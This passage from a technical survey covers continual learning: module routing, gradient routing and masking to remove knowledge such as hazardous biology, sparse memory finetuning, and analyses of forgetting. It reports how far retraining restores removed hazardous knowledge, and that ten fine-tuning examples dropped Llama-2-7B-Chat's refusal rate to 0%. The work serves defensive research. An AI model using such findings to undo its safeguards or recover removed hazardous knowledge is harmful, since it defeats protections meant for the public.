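On two of the four sequences, local module composition did better than separate networks even without the task identity. On the first, it also used about 16 modules instead of 24. Reusing modules therefore helped later tasks. But when the last task had altered labels, accuracy was more than 11 points lower without the task identity. This is expected because a module that relies only on the input has little information for distinguishing two tasks with similar images.

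Choosing between modules with this method also became harder when there were many of them. On sequences of 30 and 100 tasks, the method created far fewer modules than one that was given the task identity, but its accuracy was lower. A frozen module gives an old input the same score only if the layers below it still produce the same activations. A new module can also score higher and take some of the weight, as the fifth expert did in the example above.

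### Selecting feature maps while replaying old examples

A network may also not be told where one task ends and the next begins. *Dynamically Modular and Sparse General Continual Learning* (Varma, Arani and Zonooz, 2023) presents Dynamos, a method that does not rely on these task boundaries. In selected layers, a small network chooses which feature maps to keep for each image and sets the rest to zero. It is rewarded when the prediction is right and the share of maps kept is close to a target, and penalised when the prediction is wrong. Another loss encourages similar choices for images of the same class and different choices for different classes. Dynamos also replays stored images and trains the network to reproduce its original outputs and choices for them.

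Varma and colleagues tested Dynamos on a stream of rotating handwritten digits with no clear task boundaries, showing each image once. Ordinary training reached 18.7% accuracy. With 100 stored images, replay alone reached 61.2% and Dynamos reached 64.4%. With 500, they reached 88.2% and 90.5%. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from replay, and selecting feature maps added two to three points.

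The digits 1 and 7, which look alike, activated similar sets of feature maps, while the sets for 1 and 8 overlapped least. This selectivity is partly due to the loss, which explicitly rewards choosing different feature maps for different classes.

### When to stop training the router

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a case simple enough for mathematical proof. In each round, one task arrives at random from a fixed pool of linear regression problems. A router sends the whole task to a single expert, which makes the smallest weight change that fits the new data. The router has a load-balancing loss and a second loss that multiplies each expert's routing probability by how far its weights have just moved. The second loss favours experts that already suit the task, because their weights hardly need to change.

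With enough experts, each one specialises in a single task and then stops changing, so it forgets nothing further. But the router must also stop learning, because further updates shrink the gaps between the experts' scores until it starts to choose the wrong experts. This is probably because the second loss disappears once the experts stop changing, while load balancing keeps pushing the scores together.

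The proof shows how this leads to errors. The router adds a little random noise to the scores so that it tries different experts. If s measures the differences between tasks, the gap between the scores of suitable and unsuitable experts starts at about s^0.75 and eventually shrinks to about s^1.75, while the noise is at most about s^1.25. With s = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02, and the noise is at most 0.06. At first the noise is too small to make the router choose an unsuitable expert, but once the gap has shrunk, it is large enough. Li and colleagues therefore freeze the router once the scores of equally suitable experts have converged.

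Adding experts helps only up to a point. In theory, N tasks need on the order of N × ln(N) experts for each task to be likely to get at least one. Beyond that, more experts take longer to settle, and the mistakes made in the meantime add to the final error. In a simulation with six tasks, divided into three groups by similarity, 20 experts took longer to converge than ten and did no better. When there are fewer experts than tasks, each expert can serve a group of similar tasks with little forgetting. However, adding experts does not help if the router cannot distinguish the tasks within a group.

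The case for freezing the router depends on tasks being drawn repeatedly from the same pool, so that the router has probably seen every task by the time it stops learning. In most continual-learning problems, a new task can arrive later, and a frozen router won't have learned where to send it. Li and colleagues found similar patterns with neural networks on CIFAR-10, but they also drew tasks from a fixed number of groups.

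### Router drift and expert drift in language models

In large models, routers and experts often change together, so either could be responsible for a drop in accuracy. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated their effects in *SAME*, using a language model that also processes images. They froze the original model, added low-rank adapters as experts, and trained the router and experts on eight tasks in sequence, saving both after each task.

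When they gave the first task's test examples to the later routers, the choice of experts moved steadily further from the original. They then took the experts saved after each later task, froze them and retrained only the router on the first task's data. This did not restore the original accuracy, so the experts had also lost some of what they had learned. The remaining loss was especially large after the second and fifth tasks.

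Xie and colleagues treat the two problems separately. Their method protects the experts by shrinking weight changes along directions that earlier inputs used heavily, much as gradient projection memory blocks them. If earlier inputs had an average squared size of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, the method would multiply steps along the first by about 1/4 and steps along the second by about 4. It also freezes selected experts during each task. The router can change freely along directions that earlier inputs hardly used. It can still change along the other directions, so old inputs can be sent to different experts. Xie and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, without storing old examples.

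Researchers disagree about whether to freeze the router. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that routing is highly sensitive to a change of subject, but argues that freezing the router limits the experts' ability to adapt too much. It recommends temporarily penalising changes to the router's scores while the model switches tasks. Its evidence warrants caution because the paper cites a reinforcement learning textbook for the claim that fine-tuning changes which experts a model selects.

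Even with frozen weights, a router can select different experts for the same text. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) points to the attention layers, which all tokens share. If training changes these layers, the router's inputs change too. Freezing the attention layers as well, as Xie and colleagues did with the original model, removes this source of drift, but any expert that changes in an early layer still alters the inputs to routers in later layers.

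## Choosing which parameters each kind of data may change

A mixture-of-experts router learns which experts to use for each input, and the way it divides inputs rarely matches subjects people would name. Developers can instead label some of the training data and decide in advance which weights each label may change. They can use this control to put chosen knowledge in a part of the network that they can later remove, or to prevent training on new facts from changing weights that old abilities depend on.

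### Gradient routing

Training finds gradients by working backwards through the network, from the loss towards the input. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the signal on each connection by a number α that can differ between training examples:

signal at v = Σ α(v, u) × (signal at u) × (rate at which u changes with v)

Here v is any intermediate result, such as a neuron's activation, and the sum runs over every u that depends directly on v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting α to 0 on all the connections leaving a neuron stops an example from changing the weights that enter it. The neuron still takes part in the prediction, whereas a task mask would switch it off.

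In Cloud and colleagues' simplest experiment, an autoencoder compressed each handwritten digit into a code of 32 numbers and reconstructed the picture from it. Digits 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. This alone might not have separated the digits, because an autoencoder trained on one group also encodes the other well enough for it to be reconstructed. They therefore added a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code to encourage each half to specialise.

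To test the split, they trained two more decoders, each of which received half of the code and could not change it. The decoder for the last 16 numbers reconstructed digits 5 to 9, but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Since it had trained on all ten digits, this failure is good evidence that the 16 numbers lacked the information needed to reconstruct 0 to 4, though it does not show what any one of them represents.

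### Removing a region from a language model

Cloud and colleagues then trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those that mention forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the total. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Add new neurons to chosen layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the target stories, shrink or even reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from them.
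3. Delete the new neurons, then briefly retrain the model on other stories to repair the damage.

An alternative is *data filtering*, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. Filtering's removal was the hardest to undo by retraining when every target story had a label. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more, because the filtered model still learned from the unlabelled target stories. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as routing was applied to more of the data.

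Cloud and colleagues ran a larger test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted these neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on general web text, and retrained it for up to 20 steps on two of the hazardous biology texts. The table shows how far the loss rose above its original value.

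| Text | Straight after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The second row shows that the effect reached beyond the 20 chosen tokens. But deletion initially harmed general text more than biology, so the neurons were far from specialised in the sense of a double dissociation. The greater loss in biology appeared only after the repair, which suggests that the model could recover its general abilities more easily than its knowledge of biology.

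### Why unlabelled data can end up in the intended region

Filtering leaves unlabelled target data in the training set. Gradient routing can still direct some of the knowledge learned from this data to the intended region, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. They suggest that labelled examples first build useful features in the region, which then help to predict related, unlabelled examples. This reduces the prediction error on those examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

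Suppose the right output for an unlabelled sentence is 1 and the region already supplies 0.8. If the other weights contribute nothing yet, the error is 0.2 instead of 1. With squared-error loss, the gradient for an output weight outside the region is a fifth of what it would be if the region supplied nothing.

In one experiment, a language model's updates for the token "California" were routed through a single residual channel in its middle layers. After training, that channel was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the updates for those tokens had not been routed this way. Adding a number to the channel's value made the model write about California.

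Absorption requires the region to be active on unlabelled data. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each labelled subject its own expert and runs only one expert per layer at a time. DEMix sent unlabelled forest stories to the general expert, so the forest expert could not help predict them. Deleting the forest expert removed the intended knowledge only when every forest story was labelled.

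### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some neurons and attention heads for the target subject. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, divides the network into these target weights and the remaining general weights, and applies different rules to three groups of data:

| Data | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
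|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Target weights only |
| Labelled as general | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For general data, the method sets the target weights to zero during prediction. This trains the model to work without those weights, which are removed after training.

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, while Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of weights. Suppose that, in the toy network that scores zebras and cars, we reserve a new neuron for cars and do not want cars to change neuron A. Masking the gradient of A's activation protects the weights entering A but not the weight leaving it, because the gradient of that weight does not depend on the gradient of A's activation. If the new neuron starts with no effect, training on the car therefore lowers the zebra's score just as it did originally.

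Selective gradient masking computes every gradient as usual, then discards those of A's incoming and outgoing weights. The zebra's score stays at 1 as long as the new neuron does not respond to stripes. In deep networks, masking activations also blocks the gradient that would have passed back through A to earlier layers, so even the target weights there receive an incomplete gradient.

Shilov and colleagues tested their method by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. At every labelling error rate they tried, their method removed more Spanish and preserved more English than the earlier form of gradient routing. It also removed more Spanish than filtering whenever any labels were missing, but it left the model worse at English than filtering did.

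They also measured gradients in a trained model with all masking switched off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text still changed mainly the target weights, as absorption predicts. The general weights received updates of similar size from both languages.

### Measuring leakage

*Leakage* is the share of unlabelled target knowledge that ends up in the general weights. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, then found which amount gave the same Spanish loss as their model after removal:

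leakage = equivalent number of Spanish tokens / number of unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage is the second number divided by the first, or about 0.007. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

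In the largest model, which was still tiny by current standards, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish data was unlabelled. Leakage was consistently higher in smaller models. These figures may understate leakage, because removing weights can raise the loss by disturbing the model as well as by removing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this disturbance elsewhere, but not in their leakage figures.

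### What removal costs

A second test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the target topic and an automatic classifier supplying the labels. Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into a *compute penalty*, the percentage by which an ordinary training run could be shortened and still reach the same loss. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
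|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and the related subjects | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on other subjects because they used the computation saved by filtering to train on more articles about those subjects. Selective gradient masking kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter but much less than the filter for biology alone. It may suit a developer who cares most about removal, but it is not better than filtering in every respect.

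Removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after either selective gradient masking or strict filtering, but only 50 after RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on target text.

Strict separation can also prevent the target region from learning its subject well. Before that region was removed, the model in the table had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it would have been of little use to a biologist. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology text change some shared weights, the penalty before removal fell to 30%, and removal still raised it to 88%.

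In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each MLP layer for every labelled subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, but changes the rest of the network only with a chosen probability. Raising this probability makes the model better at the subject but leaves more of its knowledge of the subject outside the module.

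They first tried this on children's stories, with a module for each of four topics and a probability of 0.3. They scored each model by the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. With one module switched on at a time, the model averaged 0.95 on that module's topic and 0.94 on general stories. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both, but needed a training run for every combination of topics. Neither method removed a topic completely. On one removed topic, the modular model still scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65, presumably because stories on other topics teach much of the same language.

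Roland and colleagues also tested their method on models of up to 5 billion parameters and report that its results stayed close to those of data filtering. This is the best evidence so far that routing by label works beyond very small models.

### Moving existing knowledge into removable experts

These methods control learning from the start, so they cannot separate knowledge that a finished model has already mixed together. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to relocate such knowledge in pretrained mixture-of-experts models:

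1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most for target text compared with general text. Copy them to create new experts, and scale down the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Target text changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the original ones and cannot use the new ones. Both change the router, and extra losses steer target tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them.
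3. Delete the new experts and apply RMU to what remains.

The second step uses catastrophic forgetting. The original experts still train on general text but no longer on target text, so their target knowledge should fade.

Jin and colleagues tested each version on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. They also trained each version further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

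| Version | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | not reported |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, but with the new experts put back during further training | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Before RMU, deleting the new experts left much of the knowledge in the rest of the model, so relocation was incomplete. Putting them back after RMU raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they held enough knowledge to restore the answers. In a control on another model, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed accuracy.

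The last two rows matter for anyone releasing such a model. The 42.8% figure applies only if the developer does the further training with the new experts attached and then deletes them. Someone who downloads the reduced model cannot do this, so 63.0% is the better guide to what their own training might restore. That is still well below the 78.8% for RMU alone.

The models lost general knowledge mostly in related subjects. The reduced Qwen model scored 77.2% on MMLU, a broad exam, down from 82.4% for the original. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, biology and health made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score.

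### Updating only the memory slots that new data uses unusually often

Sparse memory finetuning is a continual learning method that controls which parameters are updated. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) starts with a language model in which a *memory layer* replaces one of the MLPs. The layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value, both lists of trainable weights. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys match best and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Each of the layer's four heads reads 32 slots per token.

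Because a token reads so few slots, one might expect little interference. But when Lin and colleagues updated every slot that new data used, the model still forgot more than with their selective method. Some slots probably serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore rank slots by how characteristic they are of the new data:

score(i) = c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) × log( (|B| + 1) / (nᵢ + 1) )

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, and the sum runs over all slots. B is a set of 1,000 background batches of ordinary pretraining text, and nᵢ is the number of those that read slot i. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find words that are common in one document but rare in others.

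Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. Slot X receives 50 of them, but 999 of the 1,000 background batches also read it, so its score is 0.005 × log(1,001 / 1,000) ≈ 0.000005. Slot Y receives 20 reads, and only 9 background batches read it, so its score is 0.002 × log(1,001 / 10) ≈ 0.009. The method therefore ranks Y above X. It changes only the values of the top-ranked slots, 500 in the main experiment, and freezes everything else.

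Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after full finetuning, which updates every weight, and by 71% with low-rank adapters. With sparse memory finetuning, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two methods.

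Part of this gap may come from the optimiser. The sparse method used plain gradient steps, while the two alternatives used AdamW. When Lin and colleagues trained adapters with plain gradient steps, the best setting lowered the old score from about 0.14 to 0.09, but it also learned fewer new facts. The sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW, so the optimiser does not explain the whole gap.

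The choice of background text determines what the method protects. When Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions as background text instead of the pretraining text, the model forgot significantly more. The background counts also stay fixed during finetuning, so a slot that stores a newly learned fact may still count as unused, in which case the formula doesn't protect it when the model learns the next fact.

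### Attempts at replication

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an existing model without memory layers. They trained it on medical exam questions and checked for forgetting with trivia questions and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The table shows the versions that kept the original MLPs and added memory alongside them.

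| Training method | Medical questions | Trivia questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.15 |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF ranking | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.77 |
| Sparse memory, KL ranking | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.72 |
| Low-rank adapters | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.47 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.91 |

KL ranking compares a slot's share of all reads in the batch with its share in the background, instead of counting how many background batches read it. With this ranking, the model forgot very little but improved on the medical questions only about half as much as it did with adapters. It learned almost nothing with the original TF-IDF ranking, although letting training adjust the strength of the memory raised the gain to 2.5 points.

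This supports the claim that the sparse method causes little forgetting, but not the claim that it learns as much as competing methods. Gupta and colleagues used only one training setting for the adapters, so we do not know how much the adapters would forget if training stopped at the same modest gain.

Replacing the original MLPs with memory worked badly, cutting the trivia score to between 17.9% and 20.7%. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), had used replacement and reported minimal forgetting. It is weaker evidence because it compares the method only with full finetuning and describes its training data inconsistently. A replication by an independent group, on a larger model and a longer series of tasks, would be more informative.

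### What a known location explains

Routing for removal restricts updates to keep all knowledge of a subject inside the chosen region, so its main failure is leakage out of that region. Sparse memory finetuning restricts them to protect older abilities, and a new fact may be spread over any number of slots as long as those abilities do not depend on them.

Success at one aim therefore does not establish success at the other. In selective gradient masking, for example, text labelled as general can still change the weights that supply the target region's inputs, so the region could stop working, as a frozen circuit could. None of the gradient routing experiments described above trained a model on several subjects in turn and then retested it on the earlier ones.

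Both approaches help locate the parameters to examine. Lin and colleagues searched for the slots that a model reads both when processing every paraphrase of a fact and when answering a question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. For one question, about the name of a cat in a television series, they found 169 such slots, and updating 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly. This narrows the search greatly, but it does not show what each slot contributes or how later layers turn the values into a name.

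Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring a known region for strong activity, to detect when a model is using a particular ability. This requires the region to have low activity the rest of the time, but in one of Jin and colleagues' models, the experts for hazardous biology still received about 20% of the routing weight on general text.

As with task masks, the labels limit how much a region's location can explain. The Wikipedia model had a single label for all of biology, and finer labels would give people smaller regions to study. Roland and colleagues divided a fixed share of their stories among 4 to 20 topics, each with its own module. The model learned the topics nearly as well as an ordinary model did, but as the number of topics grew, it did slightly better on topics whose modules were switched off.

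## What inspection of sequentially trained networks has shown

Early relearning experiments showed that a network can fail an old task without having lost the knowledge needed for it. Researchers have compared networks before and after they learn a new task, first layer by layer and more recently feature by feature.

### Which layers change

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. They measured how much each layer changed with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two sets of activations match in which images they represent as similar. The layers near the input hardly changed during training on the second task, while those near the output changed a lot.

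To test whether these changes caused the forgetting, they reset some layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers restored much more of the first task's accuracy than resetting the same number of low ones. Elastic weight consolidation and replay both worked mainly by keeping the high layers stable.

However, a layer can have a low CKA score without having lost information. Stretching its activations along some directions lowers the score but leaves every image as distinguishable as before. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) therefore used a *linear probe* in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. They froze the network, trained a new output layer on the old task's data and tested it on other images from that task. The table shows their results for a ResNet on the same two tasks, next to the CKA scores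 from Ramasesh and colleagues.

| Block of layers | Probe accuracy after task 1 | Probe accuracy after task 2 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| Second | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
| Third | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| Fourth | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| Fifth | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| Last | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

In the fifth block, the probe's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, although a CKA of 0.31 suggests drastic change. In the last block, the probe's accuracy fell by 5.7 points, while the network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 64%.

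The gap was wider after ten tasks made from CIFAR-100. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide raised the probe's accuracy to 70.5%, but the network's own accuracy only to 21.2%. This may explain why Ramasesh and colleagues, who measured accuracy at the output, found that width made little difference to forgetting.

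Probe scores can make forgetting look too mild. A probe on the first block alone scored 63.5%, so general visual features that the second task also needs account for much of the score. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) argue that the loss should be compared with what the network learned from the task. Suppose a probe scores 70% before the network trains on a task, 80% afterwards and 71% after later tasks. The score has fallen by only 9 points, but that is 90% of what the task had added. Using this comparison, they found that forgetting in the activations tends to be as catastrophic as forgetting at the output.

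### Destroyed, unread or moved

The same drop in accuracy on an old task can have three causes. Later training may have destroyed the network's representation of the task. The representation may be intact, but the output layer no longer maps it to the correct outputs. Or the representation may have moved to other neurons or directions that the old output layer does not use.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of (1, 0) for a zebra and (0, 1) for a car. The output weights are (1, −1), and a positive score means "zebra". After training on a new task, we can test the network with its current output weights, with the old ones restored, and with weights refitted to zebras and cars.

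| What happened | Zebra | Car | Current output weights | Accuracy now | Old weights put back | Weights refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Moved | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Destroyed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Refitting the output layer shows whether the activations still contain the information needed for a task, and restoring the layer's old weights shows whether that information is still encoded in the same way. In Davari and colleagues' experiment, each task had its own output layer, which did not change during training on the other task. Most of the lost accuracy must therefore have come from activations that shifted but still separated the classes.

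The distinction matters for interpretability as well as performance. If a zebra detector moves to another neuron, refitting the output layer restores the network's ability to recognise zebras, but describing the original neuron as a zebra detector is now wrong.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call forgetting *shallow* when a probe can recover the lost performance and *deep* when it cannot. They found that replaying a few old examples prevented deep forgetting, but that preventing shallow forgetting took far more. A few stored images keep the classes apart in the network's activations, but many boundaries separate those images perfectly, and most of these boundaries misclassify other images of the same classes. The gap between the two kinds of forgetting was much smaller when each task had its own output layer. Pretrained networks showed hardly any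 deep forgetting.

Information that the network no longer reads can still fade. According to their theory, once the network has fully learned the new task, gradient steps change only the directions that the new task uses. Old information in other directions stays unless training includes *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, each step multiplies the average old signal in those directions by 0.99995, so half of it disappears after about 14,000 steps.

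### Spurious forgetting in language models

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether language models lose facts or only access to them. They invented biographies, so that they knew exactly which facts a model had seen, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 imaginary people.
2. They trained it to answer questions about the same people.
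3. They trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

Within 150 steps of the third stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained saved copies of the model on questions about half of the original facts. On the other half, which the retraining did not include, accuracy was nearly 100% for the copy saved after 150 steps and 96% for the one saved at the end. The retraining could not have taught these answers, so the model must have kept the facts.

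They call this *spurious forgetting* and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task. In their safety example, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals restored the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies because the ten refusals directly demonstrated the behaviour being tested.

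Freezing the input embeddings and the bottom seven layers during the third stage raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 13%, while replaying 20% of the old data reached 77%. The benefit of freezing depends on the task. In another model, freezing three layers from the start raised the average score on a series of instruction tasks from 47% to 53%. However, it lowered the success rate of edits to the model's factual knowledge from 62% to 54%.

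These results seem to conflict with the finding that forgetting in image classifiers comes mainly from the high layers. But Ramasesh and colleagues undid changes to layers after training, while Zheng and colleagues prevented them during training, which also alters what the remaining layers learn. The models and tasks differed too, so neither result gives a general rule about which layers to protect.

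### A shared shift that hides old facts

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can lose access to many facts at once. They also used invented biographies, but divided the possible answers, such as cities, into two sets. Some of the original people had answers from the first set and others from the second, while the new people had answers only from the second.

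During training on the new people, recall of first-set answers collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined. Recall collapsed because training on the new facts shifted the model's activations in a common direction that favoured second-set answers. Suppose the correct answer, Boston, scores 5. Paris, also a first-set answer, scores 3, and Lima, a second-set answer, scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every second-set answer, Lima scores 6 and the model answers incorrectly. The model has not lost the fact, because Boston still scores higher than Paris.

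Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in scores across all old facts of the same type. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. That decline came from changes specific to each fact, which do not cancel out.

The recovery depends on the model's normalisation layers, which hold the overall size of the activations fixed. When the shared part grows, the part that identifies each fact therefore shrinks. At first this lowers the loss, because the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the larger shared part obscures them, and further training reduces it. In a simplified model without normalisation, the old facts never returned.

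In the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B, recall of old facts recovered during training on invented people but not during training on real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think this is because the type of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful. They then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the hidden facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts. They tested only one pretrained model.

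The harmful change was along a direction in the weights that affected many facts together. A search for individual neurons that had stopped storing particular facts could easily have missed it, just as tests of single neurons can miss functions that occupy separate subspaces.

### Following individual features

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as a change in the direction or strength with which a network represents each feature. They treat a feature as a list of numbers φ, one per neuron, and measure how much of a layer's capacity it has to itself:

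capacity of feature i = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If the angle between them narrows to 60 degrees, each capacity falls to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, because its overlap with the longer feature now matters more.

One study followed features through training with a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several saved copies of a network. The network was an image transformer trained on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn, with the task identity given. The features that mattered most for each task generally grew stronger while the network learned that task and weaker afterwards, but their directions did not overlap much more than before.

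Masip and colleagues then built a new output layer from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting. The test is less decisive than refitting the output layer on old data, because the crosscoder may miss features that the network uses and because a refitted layer could give faded features larger weights. Unlike Ramasesh and colleagues, they found noticeable changes in earlier layers, whose features gained capacity, though they call their results preliminary.

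Work on language models often uses "circuit" more loosely. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* proposes restricting updates to circuits that are prone to forgetting, but its circuits are MLP blocks and early attention weights, not small sets of neurons with a known function.

### Whether explanations stay valid

A network can keep giving the right answer while the features it bases that answer on change. Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) studied this in *ICICLE* with a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned *prototypes*, such as the wing of a particular bird. The classifier uses these similarities to predict the class, and a map of them shows where it found each prototype.

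They define *interpretability concept drift* as the average change in this map:

drift = average over positions of |similarity before − similarity after|

If a prototype's similarities at four positions change from (3, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 2, 0), the drift is (2 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1. The prototype's best match also moves from the first position to the third, which is a different part of the image.

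ICICLE penalises changes in an image's similarity to old prototypes, but only in the parts of the image that match them most closely, so the network can still change how it represents everything else. ICICLE also initialises new prototypes near old ones, since a new bird's wing probably resembles a known one.

Rymarczyk and colleagues tested the method on 200 bird species, divided into four tasks. The table shows how much the regions highlighted after one task overlapped with those highlighted after later tasks (1 means no change). It also shows the average accuracy after the last task, when the network was told which task each image belonged to.

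| Method | Overlap of explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.151 | 22.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.334 | 44.5% |
| ICICLE | 0.728 | 65.4% |
| PASS, without prototypes | not applicable | 77.5% |
| All tasks together | not applicable | 85.8% |

Elastic weight consolidation thus preserved explanations poorly, even though it reduced forgetting. Freezing the feature extractor prevents drift entirely, but gave an accuracy of 56.0%. ICICLE was more accurate than that, but remained about 12 points below PASS, which provides no prototypes to inspect. ICICLE's accuracy fell to 35.0% when it was not given the task identity.

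A stable explanation can also be wrong. In the image transformer that Masip and colleagues studied, the most important feature for the first task seemed to respond to backgrounds. A network that preserved such a feature would score perfectly on a measure of drift. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) therefore also aims to keep the regions an explanation marks as important on meaningful parts, such as wings or wheels, and off the background.

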